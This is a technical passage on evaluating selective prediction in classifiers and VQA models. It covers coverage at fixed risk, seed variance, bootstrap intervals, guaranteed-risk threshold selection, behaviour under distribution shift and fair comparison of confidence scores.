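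Zhou and colleagues also tested the SELE score, which Franc and colleagues had proposed as an easier-to-optimise substitute for AURC. It uses $j/n$ as the weight, so a larger sample does not bring it closer to AURC, and it stayed too low in the experiments. Franc and colleagues had argued that twice the SELE score is always at least as large as AURC, but Zhou and colleagues found a counterexample with five cases, of which only the most confident is wrong. That error has a weight of 2.28 in AURC and 2 in the doubled score.

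Albzour and Lam's study of cervical cell images shows how much a single prediction can matter at realistic test-set sizes. The average AURC over five folds was 0.0045 for the single network and 0.0022 for the ensemble. They made 31 and 25 errors in total, or about five or six per fold. If the ensemble's most confident prediction, out of about 183 in one fold, had been wrong instead of right, that fold's AURC would have risen by about 0.03 and the five-fold average by about 0.006, enough to make the ensemble's average worse than the single network's.

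### Spread between training runs

The seed fixes the random choices made in training a network, such as its initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in seed can have nearly the same accuracy but noticeably different coverage at low risk. Whitehead and colleagues trained Pythia and CLIP-ViL ten times each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs, in percent, for the selector and vector scaling.

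| Model and score | Accuracy | C@1% | C@5% | C@10% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, vector scaling | 64.90 ± 0.09 | 6.22 ± 0.47 | 24.37 ± 0.43 | 40.68 ± 0.29 | 14.15 ± 0.08 |
| Pythia, selector | 64.63 ± 0.10 | 8.30 ± 0.36 | 25.87 ± 0.35 | 41.71 ± 0.41 | 13.94 ± 0.07 |
| CLIP-ViL, vector scaling | 69.97 ± 0.11 | 12.43 ± 0.69 | 36.02 ± 0.29 | 54.03 ± 0.37 | 10.55 ± 0.06 |
| CLIP-ViL, selector | 70.01 ± 0.13 | 15.66 ± 0.71 | 37.92 ± 0.25 | 55.81 ± 0.41 | 10.18 ± 0.07 |

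In percentage points, C@1% varies about four to six times as much between runs as accuracy does. The difference is larger in relative terms, with a standard deviation of 4% to 8% of the mean for C@1%, 0.7% to 1.8% for C@5%, and less than 0.2% for accuracy. A single run can therefore be good enough for reporting accuracy but a poor basis for reporting C@1%.

ViLBERT leads the more accurate CLIP-ViL by 0.66 points in C@1%, but the ViLBERT figure comes from a single run. If ViLBERT's runs vary as much as CLIP-ViL's do in the table, that lead is about one standard deviation, and another seed could well have reversed the order.

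Wieczorek and colleagues plot the spread over their three seeds as error bars but give no numbers, so it can't be compared exactly with the ten-run figures. Neither paper reports NLL, so we can't tell from them whether NLL varies more or less than coverage between runs.

Their error bars show the standard error, whereas Whitehead and colleagues give the standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how much one run differs from another, which matters to someone who will train a model once. The standard error describes how precisely the runs determine their own average. With $S$ runs, it is

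$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{S}}.$$

For CLIP-ViL's C@1% with the selector, a standard deviation of 0.71 points gives a standard error of 0.22 for ten runs and would give 0.41 for three. A reader who confuses the standard deviation with the standard error would misjudge the spread between runs by a factor of 3.2 with ten runs or 1.7 with three.

Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread well. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to six times it with three runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. This uncertainty widens the 95% interval for the mean, which, with an observed standard deviation of 0.71 points, is plus or minus 1.8 points for three runs and 0.5 points for ten.

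On VQA v2, Variational VQA improves C@1% over AdamW by between 4.9 and 9.1 points, which is larger than this uncertainty. If both methods had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. There is no such estimate for NLVR2, where the runs should vary more because the test set is smaller.

Reporting the best run instead of the average adds another upward bias. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.5 above. For CLIP-ViL with the selector, reporting the best of ten seeds would add about 1.1 points to C@1%.

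### Why more runs do not repair a small test set

All the runs in such an experiment usually face the same test questions. If the sample happens to contain an unusual number of misleading questions, every run will look worse than it should. Averaging over runs cannot remove this shared error. If $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is its standard deviation and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs, the average of $S$ runs has a variance of about

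$$\sigma_{\text{test}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S}.$$

Suppose C@1% has an error of 3 percentage points shared by all runs and a spread between runs of 1 point. The standard deviation of the average is then 3.06 points with three runs, 3.02 with ten and 3.00 with a hundred. Quadrupling the number of test questions would cut the standard deviation to about 1.5 points. An error bar showing only the spread between runs would shrink to 0.1 points with a hundred runs, although the average would still be uncertain by about 3 points.

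The shared error can be substantial even on a very large test set. For VisualBERT with the selector, the approximation above gives C@$r$ a standard deviation of 0.9 points on 106,338 questions, or a little less after allowing for partial credit. The standard deviations between runs in the table are 0.36 to 0.71 points, so the standard errors of the ten-run averages are only 0.11 to 0.22. The test questions are therefore probably the larger source of uncertainty in those averages. Much of the shared error cancels when two methods answer the same questions, so the difference between them can be more certain than either method's score.

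Ortiz's experiment is an extreme case because it used an existing model with the randomness in its answers turned off. Repeating it should give nearly the same 300 answers each time, so the spread between runs would be close to zero, but the strictest result would still depend on one error in 52.

Cross-validation mixes the two sources of variation. In Albzour and Lam's study, each fold had a different training set and different test images, and the standard deviation of AURC over the folds was 0.0018 for the single network. We can't tell from this figure how much of the variation came from training and how much from the small number of test images in a fold.

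### A bootstrap over cases and runs

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. To cover the uncertainty from both the test cases and the training runs, it has to resample both. This requires a table of each run's confidence score and loss on every test case.

1. Draw $S$ runs at random from the $S$ available, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
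2. Draw $n$ test cases in the same way, and use this one draw for all the runs.
3. Compute C@$r$ for each drawn run on the drawn cases, choosing the threshold afresh each time.
4. Average the results over the drawn runs and store the average.
5. Repeat these steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the stored averages is an approximate 95% interval.

Step 2 uses the same cases for all runs because drawing separate cases for each run would treat the runs' shared error as if it averaged out. Skipping step 1 and keeping all the runs gives the uncertainty due to the test cases alone, and skipping step 2 gives the part due to the runs.

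The bootstrap should resample related test cases as a group. VQA v2, for example, has more than five questions per picture in its training set, and a model that misreads a picture may get several of its questions wrong. Drawing questions one by one would therefore make the interval too narrow, so the bootstrap should draw pictures and include all the questions about each one. The same applies to several scans of one patient or several values from one receipt.

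The computation is fast because each run's cases need sorting only once. A bootstrap sample only changes how many times each case counts, so one pass through the sorted list gives the new curve. Copies of a case have the same score, so the model must accept or decline them together, like any other tied cases.

The interval has weaknesses, mostly when data are scarce:

- With three runs, one draw in nine consists of the same run three times, and the bootstrap underestimates the spread between runs by about 18% on average. With a single run, it cannot estimate that spread at all.
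- It cannot invent errors that the test set happens to lack. If the 200 most confident answers are all right, they will be right in every bootstrap sample too.
- Each bootstrap sample takes its own maximum over thresholds, so the interval inherits the upward bias of C@$r$ and may be too high as a whole.
- If the seeds changed only the initial weights and the order of the examples, the interval does not show how results would vary with a different training set.

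It helps to look at the stored averages as well as the interval. If they fall into separate clusters, for example near 5% and near 20%, C@$r$ depends on whether one or two confident errors are in the sample. Measuring coverage at a looser risk level will then be more informative than computing a more elaborate interval.

### Averaging over runs

There are several ways to combine runs into one figure, and they answer different questions. Suppose two runs have these selective risks, and that both risks keep rising beyond 60% coverage:

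| Coverage | Risk, run 1 | Risk, run 2 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 1.8% |

Run 1 has a C@1% of 60% and run 2 has 20%, so the average is 40%. This is the coverage a user can expect after training one model and finding the right threshold for it.

Averaging the curves first gives a lower figure here. With linear interpolation between the first two rows, the average risk reaches 1% at about 33% coverage. At that coverage, run 1 has a risk of about 0.5% and run 2 about 1.5%, so a user who deployed run 2 would exceed the 1% limit. An averaged curve shows the typical shape, but reading C@$r$ from it does not give the average C@$r$.

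Pooling puts the predictions of all runs in one list and applies one threshold to them. The result depends on whether the runs' scores are on the same scale. If every score in run 2 is higher than every score in run 1, lowering the threshold accepts all of run 2's answers before any of run 1's. The pooled risk reaches 1% after a fifth of run 2, which is 10% of the pooled list, and stays above 1% after that. The pooled C@1% is therefore 10%, although each run has a C@1% of at least 20%. Pooling makes sense only if the deployed system will use one threshold for several models.

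Pooling runs also makes a test set look larger than it is. Ten runs on 1,000 questions produce 10,000 predictions, but only 1,000 of the questions are different. A confidence interval computed as if the 10,000 predictions were independent would be much too narrow.

An ensemble of the runs is a different system that takes more compute to run, and its C@$r$ can be far from the average of the single runs. On NLVR2, three BEiT-3 base models trained with AdamW had an average C@1% of 11.61%, while their ensemble had 26.07%. Accuracy rose only from 83.45% to 84.90%.

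Ensembling also changed the ranking of the four training methods on that dataset. Variational VQA had the highest C@1% among single BEiT-3 base models, at 23.36%, but the lowest among ensembles of three, at 25.94%, although all four ensembles were within two points of each other. Wieczorek and colleagues suggest that the small dataset makes these figures sensitive to individual cases. Each ensemble figure also comes from a single group of three runs, so the variation between ensembles is unknown.

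## Choosing the threshold before seeing the test data

The phrase "coverage at 1% risk" can refer to two quantities. One is C@1%, the largest coverage any threshold achieves on the test set with a risk of at most 1%. Finding that threshold requires the answers to the test questions. The other is the coverage of a threshold chosen beforehand to target a risk of 1%. A deployed system can only use a preset threshold, and its risk on new cases may be above or below the target.

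### Best coverage and preset coverage

In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) report both quantities for the same models on VQA v2. They set each threshold on about 22,000 validation questions and applied it to 106,000 test questions. They tested CLIP-ViL and two sizes of OFA, a more accurate model that writes its answers word by word.

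The selectors differ in the labels they learn from. With "own labels", a selector learns from the model's results on the model's training questions, which can look too good because training included the answers. With "peer labels", ten other models each train on nine tenths of the data and answer the remaining tenth, and the selector learns from those results.

| Model and score | Best coverage on the test set at 1% risk | Coverage with preset threshold | Risk with preset threshold |
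|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL, selector with peer labels | 18.40% | 16.78% | 0.85% |
| OFA-Base, answer probability | 14.88% | 4.32% | 0.82% |
| OFA-Base, selector with own labels | 26.64% | 27.88% | 1.14% |
| OFA-Base, selector with peer labels | 27.71% | 27.84% | 1.00% |
| OFA-Large, selector with peer labels | 32.92% | 32.79% | 0.99% |

The two OFA-Base selectors show why papers prefer to report maximum coverage. With preset thresholds, their coverages are almost identical, but the selector with its own labels makes more errors. At equal risk, the selector with peer labels has about one percentage point more coverage. Whitehead and colleagues likewise explain that they report maximum coverage because it removes the choice of threshold from the comparison, so that only the scores differ.

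Someone using OFA-Base with answer probability as the confidence score would get much less than the best coverage. The risk-coverage curve is almost flat between 4.32% and 14.88% coverage, because the additional answers have an error rate of about 1.07%. A small difference between the validation and test questions can therefore change the threshold a lot. The best coverage also tends to be too high, because its threshold is chosen on the test set and so partly fits chance variation in it.

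### Matching the target on validation data

The simplest method is to choose the threshold that gives the most coverage at the target risk on labelled validation cases. When Whitehead and colleagues did this with VisualBERT, the risk on the test questions differed from the target by at most 0.26 percentage points, for targets from 1% to 20%. A difference of that size hardly matters when the target is 10%, but it is about a quarter of a 1% target.

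Dancette and colleagues did the same for 15 combinations of model, training data and score. The test risk was between 0.72% and 1.18% for a target of 1%, between 4.55% and 5.23% for 5%, and between 9.60% and 10.35% for 10%. Seven of the 15 combinations exceeded the 1% target, which is expected because the method aims for the target itself, with no safety margin.

A paper that uses preset thresholds needs to report the realised risk next to the coverage. A user who must stay below the risk limit needs a margin, and its size should depend on the number of labelled cases.

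### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv calculate this margin with a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk. The user chooses a risk limit $r$ and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, and supplies $m$ labelled cases not used in training.

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence score and start with the threshold in the middle of the list.
2. Count the accepted cases $n$ and the errors $e$ among them.
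3. Compute an upper limit $b$ on the true risk at this threshold.
4. If $b$ is below $r$, move to a looser threshold, halfway along the remaining part of the list. Otherwise, move to a stricter one in the same way.
5. Stop after $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ thresholds, and return the last one with its limit.

The limit $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}.$$

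The left side is the probability of seeing $e$ errors or fewer if the true risk were $b$. At any higher risk, so few errors would be even less likely. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ corrects for trying several thresholds. The probability that a given threshold's true risk exceeds its limit is at most $\delta/k$, so the probability that this happens for any of the $k$ thresholds is at most $\delta$. The returned limit can still be far from the target if the score ranks cases badly, so users need to check it.

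For a single threshold fixed beforehand, $k$ is 1. If the model makes no errors, the equation becomes $(1-b)^n = \delta$. Certifying a risk of 1% with 95% confidence then requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or at least 299 accepted cases without an error. The model needs more accepted cases if it makes errors:

| Errors | Accepted cases needed | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|
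| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 10 | about 1,700 | 0.59% |
| 100 | about 11,800 | 0.85% |

With few labelled cases, the measured risk must be far below 1% to certify a risk of 1%. Correcting for several thresholds makes this requirement stricter. With 5,000 labelled cases, the search covers 13 thresholds, and the correction raises the number of error-free answers needed from 299 to 554.

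Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids this correction. The user lists the thresholds in advance, tests them from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can select a threshold whose risk is too high only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The list should start with a threshold that accepts at least 299 cases, because one that accepts fewer cannot pass.

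Geifman and El-Yaniv's best-known result is on ImageNet, where they counted an answer as right if the true class was among the model's five most likely. They set thresholds on about 25,000 images and tested them on another 25,000, with $\delta$ = 0.001. At a risk limit of 2%, ResNet-50 answered 59.35% of the test images and got 1.89% of those wrong, while VGG-16 answered 53.51% and got 1.79% of those wrong. On CIFAR-10, at a risk limit of 1%, a VGG-16 network answered 78.56% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

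But the published figures do not support the stated 99.9% confidence. For ResNet-50, they imply about 269 errors among the 14,850 accepted images in the half used to set the threshold. Solving the equation with these counts gives an upper limit on the risk of about 2.3% at 99.9% confidence, not 2%. The 2% limit would hold with roughly 95% confidence, and only for a single threshold fixed beforehand. The risk on the test images was below the target in every experiment, but that is weaker evidence than the guarantee would be.

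The guarantee applies to the average risk over the whole population, not to any particular batch of answers. If the true risk is 1%, a batch of 100 accepted answers still has a 26% chance of containing two or more errors.

### Guaranteed coverage for mass spectra

*When should we trust the annotation?* applied this procedure to identifying molecules from their mass spectra, again with $\delta$ = 0.001. It set thresholds on half of the 17,556 test spectra and measured coverage and risk on the other half. The table gives its results for an ensemble of five transformers. The right molecule was the ensemble's top candidate for 17% of the spectra, among its top 5 for 36%, and among its top 20 for 57%.

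| Risk limit | Coverage, top 1 | Risk, top 1 | Coverage, top 5 | Risk, top 5 | Coverage, top 20 | Risk, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | – | 7.67% | 6.84% | 15.54% | 6.74% |
| 15% | 1.80% | 5.70% | 9.23% | 10.00% | 32.71% | 12.75% |
| 20% | 5.14% | 13.08% | 14.99% | 16.95% | 42.48% | 17.35% |
| 30% | 8.74% | 24.51% | 28.05% | 26.24% | 64.91% | 27.99% |
| 50% | 18.25% | 47.63% | 55.80% | 47.06% | 99.97% | 42.80% |

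The realised risk was below the limit in every case, with the widest margin where the system answered least. At a 15% risk limit for the top candidate, the system accepted only about 160 spectra and was wrong on 5.7% of them. A larger calibration set would allow a looser threshold and more answers.

The binomial formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful here. The 17,556 spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, about six per molecule, and a system that fails on one spectrum of a molecule may well fail on the others. The true confidence could then be lower than 99.9%. If the two halves contain spectra of the same molecules, testing on the second half would not reveal the problem.

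### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control also chooses a threshold from labelled calibration cases, but its original version gives a different kind of guarantee, which applies only to losses that never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk doesn't qualify, because it can rise when the model declines more cases. The guarantee does cover a loss that is 1 when the model gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise.

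With $n$ calibration cases and $E$ accepted errors among them, the method picks the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{E + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next case being an error. With 1,000 calibration cases and $\alpha$ = 1%, the model may answer at most nine of them incorrectly. The probability that it will answer the next case and get it wrong is then at most 1%.

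This guarantee is weaker than a 1% limit on selective risk in two ways:

- **It counts errors as a share of all cases.** A model that answers 20% of cases could be wrong on 5% of its answers and still meet the limit.
- **It holds on average over calibration sets.** The particular set that a user happens to draw may give a threshold with a higher risk. Selection with guaranteed risk limits the probability of this to $\delta$.

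Some work from 2026 adapts the method to selective risk. Lin and Dong's running total, introduced earlier, subtracts the limit $\alpha$ from the loss of every accepted case. An accepted error counts $1-\alpha$, an accepted correct answer $-\alpha$, and a declined case zero, so the total is at most zero exactly when the selective risk is at most $\alpha$. Because this total can rise or fall as the threshold becomes stricter, conformal risk control has only an asymptotic guarantee here, which becomes exact as the calibration set grows.

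Salem and colleagues use the name "conformal risk control" for a method that computes the binomial limit from selection with guaranteed risk. Their own version divides $\delta$ by the number of groups, which is meant to keep selective risk below the risk limit in every group at once with probability $1-\delta$. For a 10% risk limit and 95% confidence, a single group needs 29 accepted cases without an error, while each of five groups needs 44.

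Their method tries 100 thresholds in each group and keeps the loosest one that passes. It does not correct for these 100 attempts, so the probability of exceeding the limit can be higher than stated. It can also satisfy the limit by declining every question, as it did for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

### Effective reliability

Whitehead and colleagues propose the penalty-based score mentioned earlier for users who would rather set a penalty for errors than a tolerable risk. They call it effective reliability and write it $\Phi_c$, where $c$ is the penalty for a completely wrong answer. They tune the threshold on validation data and report the average score on the test data.

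The table shows the results for CLIP-ViL, as percentages of the highest possible score.

| Method | $\Phi_1$ | $\Phi_{10}$ | $\Phi_{100}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering | 47.68 | −153.27 | −2,162.82 |
| Class probability | 54.77 | 21.93 | 2.82 |
| Selector | 55.47 | 25.93 | 8.00 |
| Perfect abstention | 70.01 | 70.01 | 70.01 |

Under effective reliability, a model that abstains exactly when its answer is completely wrong scores its accuracy, whatever the penalty for wrong answers, and a model that always abstains scores zero. The metric therefore remains defined when no threshold meets a given risk limit. It also allows a direct comparison of two models with preset thresholds, even if their risks differ.

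If answers are either right or wrong, effective reliability depends only on coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$:

$$\Phi_c = \phi\,[1 - (1+c)R].$$

Under Chow's rule, the model should answer when its chance of being wrong is below $1/(1+c)$. This cut-off is 50% for $c$ = 1, 9.1% for $c$ = 10 and 0.99% for $c$ = 100. It is the upper limit on the risk of each accepted case, so the average risk across accepted cases should be lower.

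A penalty of $c$ = 100 is therefore not equivalent to a 1% limit on selective risk. With this penalty and a selective risk of exactly 1%, the formula gives a score just below zero at any coverage. Someone for whom one error cancels out 100 right answers should use a stricter threshold than the one that gives 1% risk.

A risk limit corresponds to a penalty of $c = 1/q - 1$ for a wrong answer, where $q$ is the error rate of the cases near the threshold. For VisualBERT with the selector at 1% risk, $q$ is about 2.1%, so $c$ is about 47 if we ignore partial credit.

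Partial credit makes the relationship less exact on VQA v2. A partly right answer adds to the selective risk but is not penalized in effective reliability. Even with perfect abstention, CLIP-ViL has a selective risk of 9.86%, all of it from partly right answers. This helps explain why some models had a risk above 1% when Whitehead and colleagues tuned them for a penalty of 100.

### Thresholds on shifted data

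All these methods assume that new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. Dancette and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is false, using about 5,000 questions from AdVQA. People wrote these questions to make models trained on VQA v2 fail. The pictures come from the same collection as those in VQA v2, so only the questions are unusual.

Dancette and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary VQA v2 questions and applied them to a test set in which 10% of the questions came from AdVQA. With a target risk of 1%, 14 of the 15 combinations exceeded the target, and the highest risk was 1.83%. With a target of 5%, all 15 exceeded it, with risks between 5.75% and 6.56%.

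For OFA-Large with peer labels and a 5% target, adding the AdVQA questions raised risk from 4.99% to 6.29% and lowered coverage from 59.39% to 56.31%. These figures imply that the model answered nearly 30% of the adversarial questions and got about 30% of those answers wrong. An operator who monitored only coverage would have seen it fall by about three percentage points and could easily have missed that the error rate had risen by a quarter.

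The preset thresholds failed badly with more adversarial questions. The table compares C@1%, which uses the best threshold for each test set, with effective reliability at a penalty of 100 per wrong answer, which uses a threshold tuned on ordinary questions. Both selectors use peer labels.

| Share of AdVQA questions | OFA-Large, C@1% | OFA-Large, $\Phi_{100}$ | CLIP-ViL, C@1% | CLIP-ViL, $\Phi_{100}$ |
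|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.92% | 18.78 | 18.40% | 9.74 |
| 10% | 25.38% | 10.34 | 15.22% | 7.12 |
| 33% | 9.44% | −12.91 | 7.07% | 3.40 |
| 50% | 3.51% | −29.46 | 3.41% | −0.04 |
| 67% | 0.08% | −44.52 | 2.13% | −0.89 |

When a third of the questions were adversarial, OFA-Large could have answered 9.44% of all questions at 1% risk with the right threshold. With its preset threshold, it scored worse than a model that never answers. CLIP-ViL is less accurate on ordinary questions, but its score fell much less. It scored 3.40, which is the one exception in the paper's results to its claim that every method scores below zero with this share of adversarial questions.

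The kind of shift matters as well as the amount. Dancette and colleagues also mixed VQA v2 with VizWiz, a set of photos and questions from blind people. With half the questions from VizWiz, OFA-Base with peer labels had a C@1% of 11.81%, compared with 3.98% when half came from AdVQA. They suggest that VizWiz questions are easier for models to distinguish from familiar ones because both the photos and the questions differ.

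Salem and colleagues found in 2026 that raising the share of hard questions can break a guarantee, even when the questions themselves are familiar. They also changed the wording of the prompt, and report that recalibrating their method on data with the new wording restored its guarantees.

Training the selector on other unusual questions helps less reliably. Dancette and colleagues expanded the selector's training data with questions from VizWiz and from OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. On the test set with 10% AdVQA questions, OFA-Base's C@1% fell from 19.00% to 18.48%. Giving the selector a measure of how far each question was from the training data also made little difference.

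The most direct check is to label a sample of cases from the new setting. Testing a preset threshold requires labels only for the accepted answers. If the system answers 10% of cases, it takes about 3,000 new cases to collect 299 accepted answers. If none of the 299 is wrong, the user can certify with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. The user has to fix the sample size in advance, because extending the sample after finding an error raises the chance of certifying a threshold that doesn't meet the 1% limit.

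## Comparing methods fairly

A new method can improve selective prediction by getting more answers right or by ranking correct answers above wrong ones more reliably. Someone choosing a system to deploy can compare complete systems at the same risk level, whatever the source of the improvement. But a researcher who claims to have a better confidence score has to rule out differences in accuracy as the cause.

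Galil and colleagues give an example with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but states 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. B's confidence therefore separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, while A's doesn't separate them at all. A user who accepts at most 1% risk is still better off with B, which can answer 40% of cases while A can answer none. A user who accepts 5% is much better off with A, which can answer every case while B can still answer only 40%.

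### Swapping scores on the same predictions

The cleanest way to compare confidence scores is to apply them to the same answers, so that any difference in coverage comes from how they rank those answers.

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, ran such a test on seven models that take images and text. They asked each model to classify inputs from two benchmarks as safe or unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same question, and averaged the 15 probabilities to get each prediction. They then ranked these predictions separately by three scores: how much the probability varied across wordings, the entropy of the average, and the margin from one selected wording. The table shows on how many of the 14 pairs of model and benchmark each score had the lowest error.

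| Error measured | Variation across wordings | Entropy of the average | Margin from one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 50–100% coverage | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Average over 90–100% coverage | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| At 95% coverage | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| At 90% coverage | 6 | 8 | 0 |

With two classes, entropy ranks cases exactly as the highest class probability does, so the ordinary score was the best one for deciding when to abstain. On all 14 pairs, inputs whose probabilities varied more across wordings had more mistakes, but variation was still a worse score for this purpose.

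The margin was a weak baseline. For two of the seven models, the selected wording separated safe from unsafe inputs worse than chance. The counts also don't reflect the size of each win, and they are not 14 independent results, because all seven models classified the same inputs.

### When the predictions differ

A method that changes how a network is trained also changes its answers, so both its accuracy and its ranking change. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) describes one such method, which uses the network's own predictions to correct its training labels. The paper compares its error rates on CIFAR-10 with figures copied from earlier papers, including those for SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, which both train a network to abstain. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of a network's errors that it still accepts at 90% coverage.

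| Method | Error at full coverage | Error at 90% coverage | Share of errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptive training | 6.05% | 1.93% | 28.7% |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12% | 2.19% | 32.2% |
| SelectiveNet | 6.79% | 2.43% | 32.2% |
| Highest class probability | 6.79% | 2.89% | 38.3% |

At 90% coverage, Deep Gamblers has a lower error rate than SelectiveNet only because it is more accurate at full coverage. Both methods accept the same share of the errors they make at full coverage.

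At 90% coverage, self-adaptive training has an error rate 0.96 percentage points lower than the older network, which uses the highest class probability as its confidence score. If the older network had misclassified only 6.05% of all examples and still accepted 38.3% of those errors, its error rate at 90% coverage would have been 2.57%. About a third of the improvement therefore comes from better accuracy and two thirds from better ranking.

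Even the part of an improvement due to ranking may not come from the output trained for abstention. To check, one can also use the highest class probability as the score on the newly trained network. On networks trained to abstain, the classifier's own class scores rank answers better than the abstention output does, across coverages and datasets and with no extra computation. The training helps mainly because it produces a better classifier. A comparison that uses the highest class probability only on an ordinary network makes this gain look like an effect of the abstention output.

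If the models' predictions have to differ, researchers can measure each model's distance from its own oracle. Rabanser and Papernot do this at every coverage, so they can compare single networks with ensembles whose answers sometimes differ. Researchers still need to report accuracy alongside this distance, because a model can move closer to its oracle by becoming less accurate, as the DenseNet with added low-confidence errors did.

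### Tuning every baseline

Cattelan and Silva show how much an untuned score can distort a comparison. They split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 5,000 for tuning scores and 45,000 for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits. Their best score divides the highest logit by a measure of the size of all the logits:

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_j |z_j|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

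Only the exponent $p$ needs tuning; the network is unchanged. Tuning improved 58 of the 84 classifiers, including EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose coverage at 2% risk rose from zero to 55.3%. After tuning, a classifier's accuracy almost determined how well it performed with abstention.

This changes how to interpret the study of 523 ImageNet classifiers by Galil and colleagues, who mainly used the highest class probability without tuning. They found large differences between families of networks, with some vision transformers far ahead and EfficientNet-V2 among the worst. These results are useful to someone who will use the models without modification. They are weaker evidence that one architecture's confidence scores are inherently better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, since adjusting one number fixed the best-known failure.

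Galil and colleagues repeated the comparison after temperature scaling. The worst model families closed most of their gap to the middling ones, but the overall order stayed similar and the best vision transformers kept their lead. However, the researchers chose each temperature by NLL, which for EfficientNet-V2-XL misses most of the possible gain in how well the model ranks its predictions. So it is unclear how much of the transformers' lead would remain if every model had a score tuned for selective prediction.

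Their study is a better guide to training methods because they compared pairs of models with the same architecture and the same training except for the method being tested. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, improved AUROC more than any other training method they examined. The imitating network often ranked its answers better than the network it imitated did.

Their test of dropout was less well matched. They found that 30 dropout runs consistently made selective prediction worse, but they used entropy as the score for dropout and the highest class probability for the ordinary network, so the dropout, the entropy or both could explain the result. Wieczorek and colleagues used the highest average probability with dropout and found higher coverage at 1% risk than with a single run. They also report that the highest class probability consistently beat entropy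 on their models.

The baseline should also be tuned for the metric that the paper reports. Weng and colleagues measured the share of unsafe inputs a classifier detects when its threshold is set to target a false alarm rate of at most 5% on safe inputs. On the first benchmark, averaging 15 wordings detected 29.7%, while the single wording with the best NLL detected 17.2%. But a single wording chosen for this detection task detected 30.7%, so averaging no longer had an advantage.

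Traub and colleagues did the same when they compared AURC with AUGRC. Some of their methods have adjustable settings, such as whether to use dropout, and they chose these settings on validation data separately for each measure.

Tuning every method with equal effort is harder. Wieczorek and colleagues trained their AdamW baselines with the best settings published by the models' developers, but tuned the learning rate and one other setting of their own method themselves. If the developers chose their settings for accuracy, tuning the baselines just as carefully for high coverage might improve them.

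### Equal access to labelled data

Tuning needs labelled cases, and a method that gets more of them has an advantage. Weng and colleagues compared averaging 15 wordings, which needs no labels, with using a single wording and a recalibration, both chosen using 8,109 labelled examples. They then chose a recalibration for the average from the same options, using the same labels. The table shows the NLL on each benchmark, averaged over the seven models.

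| Method | Uses labels | Benchmark that supplied the labels | Other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 wordings | No | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| Best single wording, recalibrated | Yes | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Average of 15 wordings, recalibrated | Yes | 0.566 | 0.651 |

When both methods use the labels, the single wording's lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.020 on the first benchmark, and the order reverses on the other. Comparing only the first two rows would suggest that one well-chosen wording beats averaging on both benchmarks.

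If a selector is trained on extra labelled questions, the methods it is compared with should get those questions too, for tuning their scores or for training the model itself. If a method's main advantage is that it needs no labels, the comparison can be run twice, once without labels and once with the same labels available to every method.

### Equal compute

Variational VQA runs its network 64 times per question, while an ordinary network runs once. Wieczorek and colleagues report enough results to separate the method's benefit from that of the extra runs. The table shows the method's gain in C@1% on VQA v2, in percentage points, over AdamW with one run and with 64 dropout runs.

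| Model | Both methods run once | Both run 64 times | 64 runs against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 2.7 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| BEiT-3 base | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| BEiT-3 large | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

The method is better at equal compute on all three models, but its gain on ViLT is only a third of the gain measured by comparing 64 runs with one. Of the 6.1-point gain on BEiT-3 base, 3.4 points come from the training method with a single run, 1.9 from averaging 64 runs, and 0.8 from subtracting the standard deviation from the score.

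Ensembles are harder to compare fairly because they also take more compute to train. An ensemble of three AdamW networks needs three training runs, but only three forward passes per question. On BEiT-3 large, this ensemble has a C@1% of 36.95%, almost the same as Variational VQA's 37.05%, with about a twentieth of the forward passes. On ViLT, the ensemble reaches only 12.30%, compared with 19.68% for Variational VQA. An operator with millions of questions to answer may prefer extra training to extra passes per question, while one with few questions may prefer the reverse.

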